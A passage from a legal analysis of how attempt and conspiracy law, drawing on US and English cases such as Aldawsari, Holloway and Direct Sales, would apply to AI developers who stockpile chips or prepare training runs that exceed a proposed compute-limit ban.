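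Paragraph (e) covers possession of materials that are "specially designed for such unlawful use" or that "can serve no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances." Paragraph (f) covers possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the place planned for the crime, if doing so "serves no lawful purpose of the actor under the circumstances."

Accelerators are not specially designed for forbidden training, but parts of the training pipeline could be. A configuration file for a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens describes a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 24 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A court would have to decide whether a file counts as "materials", which the drafters in 1962 presumably did not have in mind. Software that makes an inspector's monitoring system register a training run as ordinary inference is a clearer example, because it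 has very few honest uses, such as testing the monitoring system itself.

The words "of the actor" help the prosecution because the court considers what this particular owner could lawfully do with the chips, even if other people have good uses for them. A cloud company has an obvious use for a thousand H100s, but they are harder to explain at a new company that has no customers and employs only specialists in training large models.

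The difference between "can serve" in paragraph (e) and "serves" in paragraph (f) could also matter. An owner can nearly always rent out or sell accelerators, so a defense lawyer will argue under paragraph (e) that the chips can serve a lawful purpose even if they don't at present. Under paragraph (f), the issue is what purpose the owner's possession actually serves. This is easier for a prosecutor, but the prosecutor must also prove the location. Chips wired into the cluster where the run would take place are already at the scene of the planned crime, while chips in a distant warehouse are not. A developer that rents its chips has probably still collected data and written code on the cloud company's machines.

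In *Jackson*, the robbers' kit also included a toy revolver. People can own masks, handcuffs and toy guns for innocent reasons, but these men had them in a suitcase with loaded sawed-off shotguns, in a car with a false license plate, outside a bank. The shotguns were also unregistered, which was a separate crime.

For a stock of accelerators to qualify in the same way, the prosecutor would need evidence that ruled out the ordinary explanations for it. Without a plan or configuration file for a run above the limit, the prosecutor would have to combine weaker facts, perhaps that the owner had no business able to use the chips, lied to the supplier about their purpose and put them in a building equipped to hide its power consumption. A cautious judge would want several such facts, not all explained by a single innocent cause such as commercial secrecy.

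Keeping the chips in breach of a legal cap would strengthen the case for attempt, though less than it might seem, because the purpose may still be lawful. Somebody who runs an existing chatbot on 50 undeclared H100s has broken the cap but has taken no step toward training anything.

### A student who bought bomb ingredients

The closest precedent for an attempt based on goods with lawful uses is the prosecution of Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student living in Lubbock, Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) describes the trial evidence. In December 2010 Aldawsari bought concentrated nitric and sulfuric acids. He then ordered phenol, which has legitimate uses but can be combined with those acids to make the explosive picric acid. He asked the supplier to ship it to a freight company, which refused the order and called the police. The supplier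 reported him to the FBI on February 1, 2011. Aldawsari falsely told the supplier that he was connected with a university and needed the phenol for his own research. When the questions continued, he canceled the order, placed another with a different company and later emailed himself instructions for making phenol. He had also bought laboratory glassware, a protective suit, a soldering kit, clocks, a battery tester and a stun gun.

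His writings left little doubt about his purpose. He had emailed himself a recipe that described picric acid as a military explosive. In a journal he wrote that he had sought a scholarship because it would bring him to the United States and help pay for jihad, and that the time for jihad had come. In another entry he planned to leave bombs in rented cars at rush hour. He had collected the names of dams, the home addresses of three former soldiers and the Dallas address of former President George W. Bush. Agents arrested him on February 23, 2011, and a jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. The judge sentenced him to life in prison.

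In *United States v. Aldawsari* (2014), the Fifth Circuit noted that the defendant had acquired "nearly all" of the necessary chemicals, but his lawyers did not ask it to decide whether that was enough for an attempt. They objected instead to a sentence in the jury instructions saying that some preparations, taken together with intent, may amount to an attempt. The court agreed that the sentence might mislead on its own, but upheld the conviction because the instructions as a whole had stated the substantial-step test correctly. The decision is therefore good authority on what jurors may be told, but weaker on how many of the chemicals a defendant must have.

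Nobody knows exactly what persuaded the jury, but the evidence makes the verdict easy to understand. The chemicals matched the recipe, and a student with no laboratory job had no evident use for the combination. His false story about the university suggested he knew that he would not get the phenol if he answered honestly. The addresses and the journal showed that he meant to use the explosive. Under *Rizzo* he might well have gone free, since he lacked an ingredient and had not chosen a target. His lawyers raised the lack of a final target when they challenged the sentence, and the Fifth Circuit replied that he had considered many targets and that the sentencing rule did not require a final one.

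In *United States v. Noreikis* (1973), which the court in *Mandujano* discussed, the defendants possessed the chemicals needed to make the hallucinogen DMT, and the judges held that this amounted to an attempt to manufacture it. They also warned that obtaining the instrument of a crime might be preparation in one situation but not in another.

A prosecutor could build a similar case against a developer, with chips in place of the acids and a training plan in place of the journal. The biggest difference is that the equipment would be weaker evidence of a crime than the acids were. Nitric acid, sulfuric acid and phenol in a student's apartment suggest a bomb, but lawful developers also use accelerators, a fast network and a large collection of text to make language models. The prosecutor would therefore have to rely more on the documents than in Aldawsari's case. A court following that case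 might find an attempt where a developer had installed most of the chips, written a configuration above the limit and lied about both. Convicting someone who had only placed an order would be a much bigger step.

### England's test and a proposal that failed

Under section 1(1) of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person who intends to commit an offense is guilty of attempting it if they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. The judge decides whether the facts could meet this test, and the jury decides whether they do. Parliament wanted liability to begin before the defendant's last act, but the Court of Appeal has not always allowed it to begin much earlier.

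In *R v Gullefer*, a man had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He climbed onto the track and waved his arms at the dogs, hoping the stewards would declare the race void so he could get his stake back. The court quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet asked the bookmaker for the money. In its view, an attempt begins when the defendant embarks on the crime proper.

*R v Jones* (1990) is more useful on equipment. Jones bought guns, shortened the barrel of a shotgun, disguised himself, got into the car of a man who was seeing his former lover, and pointed the loaded gun at the man. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder, even though he may still have had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger. It considered buying, shortening and loading the gun, and traveling to the scene, merely preparatory. If sawing down a shotgun is only preparation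 for murder, an English court would almost certainly regard buying accelerators, which have far more lawful uses, as only preparation for a training run.

In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man was trespassing in a lavatory with a large knife, rope and masking tape, and the prosecution said he was waiting to capture a boy. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment, holding that he had got ready but had not actually tried. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, thought this far too narrow. Its *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) observed that on the same reasoning a man could creep up behind his victim with his hands out to strangle him, and not be guilty of attempted murder if a police officer caught his wrists in time. Parliament eventually created a specific offense for facts like those in *Geddes*.

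The Commission suspected that the word "attempt" was part of the problem, because in ordinary speech it means trying. In 2007 it proposed splitting the offense in two. A new "attempt" would cover only the last acts, and "criminal preparation" would cover earlier acts that were properly part of carrying out the plan. Both would have the same maximum penalty, and a list of examples would guide the courts. The Commission intended no change in the overall scope of the law, despite the name "criminal preparation". Someone who bought a knife to use in a murder some days later would still have committed neither offense, and the same would be true of a company that bought chips for a run some months later.

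The proposal attracted little support. Police organizations liked it, but the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Bar Association did not. The Council of Her Majesty's Circuit Judges (2008) preferred to keep one offense and have courts interpret it more broadly. The judges expected prosecutors to charge both offenses as alternatives. Jurors who all agreed that the defendant had at least committed criminal preparation might then disagree about whether he had reached the last act. Because they would have to settle the attempt charge first, they could return no verdict. Defendants would also offer to plead guilty to the milder-sounding offense in the hope of a lighter sentence.

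The 2009 report left the single offense in place and recommended smaller corrections to the 1981 Act. According to the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* project page, the government accepted the recommendations but will not implement them.

The Commission and the judges agreed that England should not have a general crime of mere preparation, which China and Russia do have in some form. Both accepted specific offenses where a particular danger justified them, and the judges mentioned the offense of going equipped for theft. The realistic course for a British government that wanted to prosecute chip stockpiling would be to create a new offense of that kind.

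### The six stages under the four tests

The table below applies the tests to a new developer whose intent to exceed the limit is beyond doubt, under a law that bans both the completed run and attempts at it. No court has decided such a case, so the entries are predictions about whether a judge would let a jury convict.

An established AI laboratory would be harder to fit into the table, because its early stages were not steps in a criminal plan. The Fifth Circuit has said that possession can sometimes count as conduct, so a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory's continued possession of its chips became a step once its managers decided on the run. But keeping chips it already had would do little to corroborate criminal intent. The prosecutor would need something new after the decision, such as an order to clear other work from the cluster or a finished configuration for the forbidden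 model, and both might come only days before the launch.

| Stage | Last act | Dangerous proximity | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory | Facts that could bring the line forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raising money and planning | No | No | Very unlikely | No | Advance payment from a customer for a forbidden model (substantial step only) |
| 2. Acquiring chips | No | No | Probably not | No | Delivery of most of the chips, a written plan above the limit and lies to the supplier (substantial step only) |
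| 3. Leasing or building a data center | No | No | Possible | No | A hidden site, or equipment to defeat monitoring (substantial step only) |
| 4. Assembling data and code | No | Probably not | Likely if the chips are installed | Probably not | A finished configuration above the limit, or software that disguises the run |
| 5. Small test runs | No | Possible if the launch is days away | Probably yes | Uncertain | A fixed launch date, or tests on the full cluster with the final settings |
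| 6. Launching the full run | Yes, once it starts | Yes, and probably shortly before | Yes | Yes | A timer that will start the run without further human action |

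## Intent, impossible plans and changes of mind

A prosecutor often has to prove more about the defendant's state of mind for an attempt than for the completed crime. In much of the English-speaking world, someone who means only to injure a person seriously is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

American federal courts follow the same rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court stated in a footnote to *Braxton v. United States* (1991). Four marshals came to arrest Thomas Braxton. One of them kicked his door open twice, and each time Braxton fired a shot that lodged in the front of the door. He pleaded guilty to assault and a firearms offense but denied attempting to kill a marshal. The trial judge sentenced him as though he had, relying on the facts he admitted. The justices reversed unanimously because those facts had at least two reasonable readings.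 Braxton might have been shooting at the marshals or trying to scare them off before they came in. A stock of accelerators is similarly ambiguous, and jurors who can't tell which reading is right must acquit.

### Whether the developer must mean to exceed the limit

The Model Penal Code makes the rule more precise by dividing a crime into conduct, results and circumstances. A result is something the defendant brings about, such as a death. A circumstance is a fact that makes the conduct criminal, such as a victim's age. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) explains that someone charged with an attempt must have wanted to cause the result or believed that it was practically certain to follow. For a circumstance, the prosecutor must prove only the mental state that the completed crime requires, and if that crime requires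 none, neither does the attempt. Suppose a law against killing police officers applies even if the killer was only reckless about whether the victim was an officer. Someone who tries to kill an officer while recklessly assuming that the victim is a night guard has attempted that offense.

Suppose a statute bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and mentions no mental state. A company's directors approve training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Without telling them, an engineer sets the software to go through the text twice, which would raise the total to 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors stop the run after a week. If exceeding the limit is a circumstance, the directors may be guilty of attempt, because they intended a run that would in fact have exceeded it. If exceeding the limit is a result, they are not guilty, because they neither wanted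 nor expected it.

No court has had to classify a compute limit. Treating the excess as a result seems better, since the total builds up during the run, while a victim's age is a fact before the crime begins. A prosecutor could reply that the engineer fixed the size of the run before it started. Congress could avoid the argument by punishing only those who knowingly exceed the limit. The directors would then be innocent however the excess is classified, but the engineer, who could easily have worked out the total, probably would not be.

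English judges have disagreed about the same problem. The 1981 Act requires an "intent to commit an offence", but it is unclear whether that intent must cover every element of the offense. In *R v Khan* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that a man could be guilty of attempted rape even if he was only reckless about consent. The court took a stricter view in *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014). *Pace and Rogers and the Mens Rea of Criminal Attempt* (Child and Hunt, 2014) contrasts the two cases. In the later case, undercover officers had asked two men whether they wanted to buy stolen scrap metal, and the men accepted it although they were suspicious about where it came from. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed money-laundering offense, but the court allowed their appeal because they did not have intention or knowledge as to every element.

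In 2026 the court returned to *Khan* in *R v Pop*, another attempted rape case, and declined to apply *Pace and Rogers*. *Case in Focus* (2026), a note from Red Lion Chambers, which represented the appellant, treats the judgment as settling that an attempt needs no higher mental state than the full offense. That reading may be too broad for a ban on training runs, since a court could still prefer *Pace and Rogers* outside sexual offenses. If a British ban had no mental element at all, *Khan* might allow a court to convict someone who never thought about the limit. Teaching notes from Oxford University Press raise the same worry about a driver who backs out of his drive without knowing that his car is dangerous, but suggest that a court may well refuse to extend *Khan* that far.

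In *Pop*, the court held that someone who helps another person commit a crime is an accessory only if they know the facts that make the act criminal. On that reasoning, a cloud company would be an accessory to a forbidden run only if it meant to help and knew that the run would exceed the limit. Suspecting this from the size of the order would not be enough.

### When the ban concerns what a model can do

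Under a ban on capabilities, a model's ability to hack into computers is a result of training. To prove an attempt, the prosecutor would therefore have to show that the developer wanted the model to have that ability or was practically certain that it would. Suppose one developer sees a 60% chance that a new model will be able to automate AI research, hopes that it won't, and trains it anyway. A second developer sees only a 5% chance but is training the model for that purpose. Only the second developer is attempting to build a forbidden system, although the first is much more likely to end up with one.

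The criminal penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reportedly cover reckless violations. The developer who saw a 60% chance could therefore be guilty once the model showed the ability, but if the police stepped in earlier, prosecutors probably couldn't charge an attempt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission notes that nearly every American court that has considered reckless attempts has refused to recognize them. Colorado is the main exception. If reckless attempts were crimes, a driver who sped past a row of pedestrians might be guilty of attempting to kill each of them.

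Legislatures deal with drivers like that through separate offenses of reckless endangerment. Congress could likewise make it a crime to start a training run while knowing of a serious risk that the model will have a forbidden ability. The crime would be complete when the run started, so prosecutors would not need the law of attempt.

### Buying chips in case the ban fails

A company's directors might stockpile chips but plan to train a forbidden model only if the ban lapses or a rival breaks it first. An intent to commit a crime only if a particular event occurs is called conditional intent.

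The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). In October 1994, François Holloway and Vernon Lennon stole three cars for a New York business that took stolen cars apart, known as a "chop shop", and Lennon pointed a revolver at each driver. The federal carjacking statute covered only people who took a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm." Lennon testified that he had not planned to hurt anyone but would have used the gun if a driver had given him "a hard time." The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Holloway if he intended to harm any driver who refused to hand over a car. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, seven to two.

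In the government's brief in *Holloway v. U.S.*, Waxman, Robinson and colleagues used older cases to defend that instruction. In a 1912 Illinois case, union men aimed guns at workers from a rival union and threatened to shoot unless they took off their overalls and quit work. The workers obeyed, but the court still upheld convictions for assault with intent to murder. Waxman and colleagues argued that conditional intent is generally enough when a crime requires an intention but does not require the defendant to have carried it out. Attempt fits that description, so federal judges would probably reason the same way about an attempted training run, although the Court in *Holloway* interpreted only the carjacking statute.

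Both dissenting justices rejected this reading. Justice Thomas (1999), dissenting in *Holloway v. United States*, objected that neither the carjacking statute nor the rest of Title 18, the main federal criminal code, defines intent. Justice Scalia would have asked whether the defendant hoped the condition would come about. On his view, a company that bought chips as insurance and hoped never to use them would lack criminal intent, but under the majority's decision its hopes would probably not matter.

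Some conditions do remove the intent. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose is enough "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil" that the law is meant to prevent. A standard textbook, which Waxman and colleagues quote, illustrates this with theft. A man who takes someone's property, planning to return it only if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune, is a thief, because the owner loses the property unless an unrelated event occurs. A man who takes something that may be his own, planning to return it if it turns out to belong to someone else, is not a thief.

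A company that plans to train only after Congress repeals the ban, or only with the regulator's approval, has an even simpler defense, because it does not plan to commit a crime. Buying the chips years ahead and keeping them idle could break a separate rule on possession, but it would not be attempted training.

Planning to break the ban if a rival does so first is different, because the law would still forbid the run. A court would probably treat this condition like the aunt's fortune. A defense lawyer could argue that the condition removes the harm, because if the ban is meant to keep superintelligence from existing and a rival has already built one, a second may not make things much worse. This argument is weak because the rival's run might fail or produce something harmless, and each further run is another chance of disaster. If every developer prepares to follow the first violator, each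 also has more reason to suspect the others and to move early.

The difficulty for prosecutors is showing that the company has made up its mind. Child (2017), in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, argues that every intention to do something in the future is conditional, if only implicitly. A robber on the way to a shop intends to rob it, even though he would turn back if he found it surrounded by police. A person who is still seriously weighing the alternatives, however, has not yet formed an intention. Child draws on the philosophers Michael Bratman and Gideon Yaffe, who treat an intention as a commitment that settles what a person will do. Yaffe (2004), in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, points out that whether a defendant had the precise intention can make a difference of years in prison.

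Two companies with identical chips could therefore be in quite different legal positions. Directors who have resolved to launch as soon as a rival does have a conditional intent, while directors who have agreed to meet and decide what to do have only kept an option open. The table applies these ideas to several plans, assuming the ban is in force when the company buys its chips.

| The company will exceed the limit | Intent to commit the offense? | Reason |
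|---|---|---|
| After Congress repeals the ban | No | The run would be lawful |
| If the regulator approves the run | No | The run would be lawful |
| If another country leaves the treaty | Probably yes, if the national ban still applies | A country's withdrawal does not by itself repeal other countries' criminal laws |
| If a rival breaks the ban | Probably yes | The company would add another forbidden run |
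| If it can hide the run from inspectors | Yes | The condition concerns only the risk of getting caught |
| Perhaps, if the directors so decide later | No | They have not yet decided |

A firm conditional intent does not turn a purchase into an attempt, because the prosecutor must separately prove a substantial step. Holloway's victims had to hand over their keys within moments, but a company may wait years for a rival to break the ban, and the rival may never do so. For Child, an unlikely condition is no reason to deny that someone intends the crime, but under *Rizzo* it would show that the crime was not close. A company whose code is ready and whose staff watch a rival's data centers for signs of a launch is at more risk of an attempt conviction than one that only has a warehouse of crated chips.

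### Fake chips, undercover sellers and hopeless plans

Someone who pays for H100s and receives relabeled gaming cards can't carry out a large training run, and neither can someone who orders them from an undercover agent with nothing to sell. This kind of impossibility is rarely a defense. Under section 5.01(1) of the Model Penal Code, a defendant's conduct is judged by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. New Jersey Courts' *Attempt*, a model jury instruction, notes that the state's statute rejects the defense outright.

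In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the defendants had allegedly tried to buy the secrets of making the cancer drug Taxol from an undercover FBI agent. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors could prove an attempt to steal trade secrets without proving that the documents in the case contained any. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *R v Shivpuri* (1986). Customs officers had caught Pyare Shivpuri with a package that he believed held illegal drugs but that contained only harmless vegetable matter. The judges upheld his conviction for attempt and overruled their own decision from the year before.

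A buyer who gets fake chips can't use them to make a forbidden model, but there may still be grounds to punish the attempt. In a case about undercover officers who pose as children, the District of Columbia's highest court reasoned that the defendant is just as culpable and dangerous whether the target is a child or an officer. Yaffe argues more generally that whenever a state may rightly make an act a crime, it may also make the attempt a crime. Bratman (2013), in *Yaffe on Criminal Attempts*, objects that this principle, combined with Yaffe's account of what an attempt is, may lead to a conclusion that is hard to accept. Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, counts impossible attempts among three problems that have particularly baffled the courts.

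Undercover sellers would give prosecutors a recorded conversation about what the buyer wants the chips for, which they usually lack in a chip case. They also risk entrapment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* describes as a possible defense when the government induces a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. An agent who offers chips to a company already looking for a way around the limit has only provided an opportunity. But if an agent persuades a struggling startup to plan a forbidden training run by promising to buy the finished model for a large sum, that may well be entrapment.

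Some plans are so hopeless that they should not count as attempts. Under the D.C. draft, if the crime was impossible, the defendant's conduct must at least have been "reasonably adapted" to committing it. This would rule out an attempted murder charge against someone who relied on witchcraft. A single H100 at 40% utilization would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone who starts such a run on one chip has a good argument that the means were hopeless. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which is very slow but possible. If the owner plans to buy a thousand more, the small cluster is an early stage of a possible plan, and the court has to decide whether the owner has taken a substantial step.

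Mistakes about the law have different consequences from mistakes about the facts. Three developers could each make an error about the limit:

- One plans a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and believes the limit is 10^24, but it is really 10^25. This developer is innocent, because the planned run is legal and nobody can attempt an imaginary crime.
- Another plans the same run and believes the limit is 10^25, but it is really 10^24. This developer is probably guilty once the preparations go far enough, since ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. A statute that punished only willful violations might change that.
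- The last knows that the limit is 10^24 and plans what it thinks is a run of 2 × 10^24, but has made an error, and the run would use only 8 × 10^23. This developer could be guilty of attempt, because the run would have been a crime if the facts had been as it believed.

If officials can lower the limit at short notice, as Scher and colleagues propose, more developers will be mistaken about the law. Drafters could protect them with a notice period or a requirement that the developer knew of the current limit.

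### Whether stopping helps

Peaslee turned back a quarter of a mile from the building he had prepared to burn, and Holmes still thought a jury could have convicted him. The Model Penal Code would give someone like Peaslee a defense if he had abandoned the effort or prevented the crime, and if his change of mind was complete and voluntary. It isn't voluntary if the defendant stops because the crime has become harder or the police have come closer, and it isn't complete if he is only waiting for a better moment or turning to a similar target. New Jersey law and the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Criminal Attempt*, part of a model code for countries recovering from war, contain similar defenses.

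Most federal courts do not recognize abandonment as a defense to attempt. Once the defendant has taken a substantial step, giving up comes too late to avoid liability, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the penalty for an attempt is almost always the same as for the completed crime. Federal judges adopted the Model Penal Code's early starting point for attempts without its abandonment defense. English law has no such defense, though stopping voluntarily can affect the sentence, an issue that arose in *R v Hope*, a 2025 appeal over an attempt to cause grievous bodily harm.

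The choice of rule matters to a company that has installed 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, and written the code for a forbidden run. Under the Model Penal Code, its directors can escape liability for the attempt if they change their minds, cancel the run and sell the chips to a lawful buyer. The change of mind must be genuine, so selling to another company that plans a forbidden run would not help, and neither would selling on the morning that inspectors arrive. Different rules apply to withdrawing from a conspiracy.

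Under the federal rule, selling the chips would not undo the attempt. The sale might even increase the directors' risk by creating new records and perhaps leading a buyer to ask questions. Keeping the chips in storage could look safer, and it would let the company return to the plan later. The directors would still have some reason to stop, because prosecutors might decline to charge them and jurors might take the sale as evidence that the intent was never firm. But a lawyer could not promise either outcome.

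A defender of the federal rule would say that people can still change their minds without liability before they take a substantial step, and that the defense invites false claims of a change of heart. These arguments are more convincing when the step comes late. If courts treated a half-built cluster as an attempt, many companies would lose the chance to back out without liability months before they could train anything.

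Motive is another difficulty, because a company may sell its chips only because prices have risen. *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015) proposes a full defense that does not require a moral motive, but would allow a smaller punishment for the risk the person had already created. This suits a training ban fairly well, because the ban's main aim is to prevent the run. Congress could go further and protect anyone who reports a planned run, deletes its configuration and transfers the chips to a monitored site before an investigation begins.

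### What could prove the plan

The most useful evidence would come from the company's own files, especially a run plan or a budget. If the company has set aside 1,000 H100s to run a single job for nine or ten months, it has budgeted for about 10^25 FLOP. Investigators would want to know who approved the document and when. A plan from before the ban shows what the company wanted when the run was still legal, so the prosecutor would need later evidence, perhaps an order to go ahead or a payment to reserve the cluster.

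Settings from small test runs are less obvious evidence of intent. Engineers often train models of several sizes, plot how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to the size they want. A curve that extends to 3 × 10^24 FLOP suggests interest in a run of that size, but researchers also draw such curves to compare their methods with other people's models.

The learning-rate schedule of the full run would usually be stronger evidence. The learning rate controls how much the software changes the parameters at each step, and engineers normally reduce it toward the end. Many common schedules require them to enter the total number of steps in advance. A schedule long enough to take the run past the limit would be evidence of the run's intended size, even if the engineers' written plan gives a lower figure. The defense could still argue that someone copied the schedule from an older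 project, and some schedules don't specify an end point.

Messages are often the only way to learn what a company would do if circumstances changed. "If they start, we start" suggests a conditional decision, while "if they start, we need to talk" suggests that nobody has decided. A single message from an angry engineer proves little about the directors' intent, particularly if nobody replied or acted on it.

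Lies to a regulator can also help prosecutors. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime, so they could charge it without proving any plan to train. A lie's value as evidence of purpose depends on the reason for it. A company that understates its chip count may be hiding a forbidden run, smuggled hardware or a breach of a registration rule. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation if engineers tell an inspector that the cluster is only serving customers while its logs show a month of test runs for a model above the limit.

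## Conspiracy and the chip-smuggling prosecutions

Attempt law rarely covers a developer who is still raising money or buying chips, but conspiracy law often can, because the crime consists mainly of an agreement and people usually agree on a plan before they spend much on it. Conspiracy is also the main charge in several recent American cases about smuggled AI servers, which are the closest prosecutors have come to charging someone for acquiring chips.

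### What a prosecutor must prove

Section 371 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to commit any federal offense, if at least one of them does something to carry out the plan. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors could therefore charge people with conspiring to violate a ban on training runs even if Congress never mentioned conspiracy in the ban.

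The agreement can be informal, and jurors may infer it from the way people worked together. But federal courts require at least two people who intend to commit the crime, so a buyer who makes a deal only with an undercover agent is not guilty of conspiracy. That buyer would be guilty under the Model Penal Code and in many states, where only the defendant's own agreement matters. A lone plotter like Aldawsari cannot be convicted of conspiracy under either rule. AI agents can now do much of the engineering that once needed a team, but a developer who works alone with them probably cannot be convicted either, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person.

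Each conspirator must intend to join the agreement and intend that somebody commit the crime, but need not plan to commit it personally. How much they must know about the surrounding facts depends on the target offense. In *United States v. Feola* (1975), drug dealers had planned to cheat or rob their customers, who turned out to be federal agents. The Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of assaulting a federal officer without knowing the victim is one, and that conspiring to commit the assault requires no more knowledge of the victim's identity. If a training ban covered only people who knowingly exceed the limit, conspirators would have to know that the planned run was above it. If the ban had no mental element, a prosecutor could cite *Feola* against partners who agreed on a run without working out its size. The defense would reply, as in an attempt case, that exceeding the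 limit is a result, so the partners must have intended it.

The overt act can be small and lawful. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), a case against Communist Party leaders in California, the Supreme Court accepted that attending a public meeting could be enough, because the act only has to show that the conspiracy is at work. For some conspiracies, prosecutors don't have to prove an overt act. The Court held this for drug conspiracies in *United States v. Shabani* (1994) and for money-laundering conspiracies in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), because Congress had put the requirement into section 371 and left it out of the other two statutes. If Congress gave a training ban its own conspiracy clause and didn't mention an overt act, the agreement alone would probably be a crime.

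### Before the chips arrive

Suppose two founders approve a budget for a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, knowing that the limit is 10^24, and one of them emails it to an investor. They are at stage 1 and own no chips, but under section 371 both could already be guilty. If they later pay a deposit on 1,000 accelerators, the deposit is a further overt act, even though anyone else could lawfully make the same purchase. It only has to advance the plan, and need not be the substantial step that attempt requires. Rizzo and his companions would have been easy to convict of conspiracy, since the four men had agreed on a robbery and driven around looking for their victim.

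Conspiracy also suits the established laboratory, which is hard to convict of attempt because it bought its chips and wrote its code for lawful reasons. Once two managers agree to start a forbidden run, almost any step to further it is enough, such as a message telling engineers to clear the cluster. The managers must have actually decided to act, so directors who have only agreed to reconsider if a rival breaks the ban are not yet conspirators. Directors who have agreed to break the ban if the rival does probably are, because courts generally accept that a conditional agreement to commit a crime can be a conspiracy, at least when the parties think the condition is reasonably likely to occur.

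If everyone refuses to join, there is no conspiracy. When Peaslee's employee turned him down, the two had no agreement. Many states would call Peaslee's offer solicitation, the crime of asking someone else to commit a crime. The general federal solicitation statute covers only violent felonies, so a founder who asked ten engineers to work on a forbidden run would probably have committed no federal offense if all ten refused.

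None of this makes a stock of chips better evidence. The prosecutor still has to prove the plan, and must also show that at least two people shared it. But a special rule of evidence helps the prosecutor by making what one conspirator said during the conspiracy, and to further it, admissible against the others. A message from one founder to an engineer could therefore help convict a second founder who never wrote anything down.

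### When a seller or landlord joins the plan

A developer needs a chip seller and usually a cloud company or a landlord, and any of them might learn what the developer is planning. The leading cases on suppliers concern illegal whiskey, morphine and prostitution.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit thought that knowing how a customer would use the goods did not by itself make a seller a conspirator. The seller also had to "in some sense promote their venture himself" and have a stake in its outcome. The Supreme Court agreed that the merchants were not guilty, but on the narrower ground that the government had not shown they knew of a conspiracy among the distillers.

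Three years later the Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. A mail-order drug company in Buffalo had sold morphine for years to John Tate, a small-town doctor in South Carolina. By the end Tate was buying enough for about 400 doses a day, many times what an ordinary practice could use. The company had encouraged large orders with discounts, and the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that doctors were misusing its supplies. The Court distinguished sugar, which anyone may buy, from restricted goods such as narcotics and machine guns. A seller of restricted goods has more reason to suspect an unusual order, and if it keeps promoting such sales, a jury may infer that it wants the buyer's crime to succeed.

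In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court held that a man who ran a telephone answering service was not a conspirator merely because he knew that several of his customers were prostitutes. The court listed facts from which a jury might infer that a supplier shares the customer's purpose: inflated prices, goods with no legitimate use, or a volume of sales far out of proportion to legitimate demand. None of these was present in Lauria's case. The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for sufficiently serious crimes, but prostitution was a misdemeanor, and the court declined to set a rule for all felonies.

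Inside the United States, accelerators are now more like Falcone's sugar, because American companies may buy as many as they can afford. If a law capped private stocks, as Scher and colleagues propose, a seller who shipped 500 H100s to an unmonitored warehouse would be closer to the drug company in *Direct Sales*. The serious-crime exception in *Lauria* could matter too, since the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act propose sentences of up to 20 years. Federal courts have been more reluctant to treat knowledge as intent, so a federal prosecutor would look for something more, for example that the supplier:

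- charged well above the market price because it knew the run was illegal
- took part of its payment as a share of the future model's revenue
- helped the customer configure the cluster for the forbidden run
- pressed the customer to order more after learning of the plan.

Hand's "stake" poses a problem for large cloud companies because several own shares in the AI developers that rent their hardware. Those shares don't make a cloud company a conspirator in a run it knows nothing about. But if its managers saw a plan for the run and kept renting out the hardware, a prosecutor could argue that they had a motive for the run to succeed, which a landlord on a fixed rent would lack.

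Deliberate ignorance is a poor defense. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test courts also use in criminal trials, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A cloud company doesn't meet that test simply by not monitoring its customers' work, perhaps because it promised them privacy, but it might well if it turned off its monitoring after an employee reported a suspicious job. Even then, the prosecutor would have proved only that the company knew, and would still need evidence that it meant to help.

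### Colleagues, and owners who work alone

Engineers at the same AI developer can criminally conspire with each other, even if a training run involves only that company's employees, and prosecutors can charge the developer too. In *United States v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1994), Hughes appealed its conviction for conspiring to defraud the government over skipped tests on electronic parts for the military. It relied on civil antitrust law, where courts often treat a company and its staff as a single actor that can't conspire with itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to extend that rule to criminal cases.

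A conspiracy requires at least two human beings. In *United States v. Stevens* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit held that a man who owned a company outright and was the only person acting for it could not conspire with it. A founder in the same position might order a thousand chips through a company without conspiring with anybody, unless a supplier or an investor had joined the plan.

### Seizures and withdrawals

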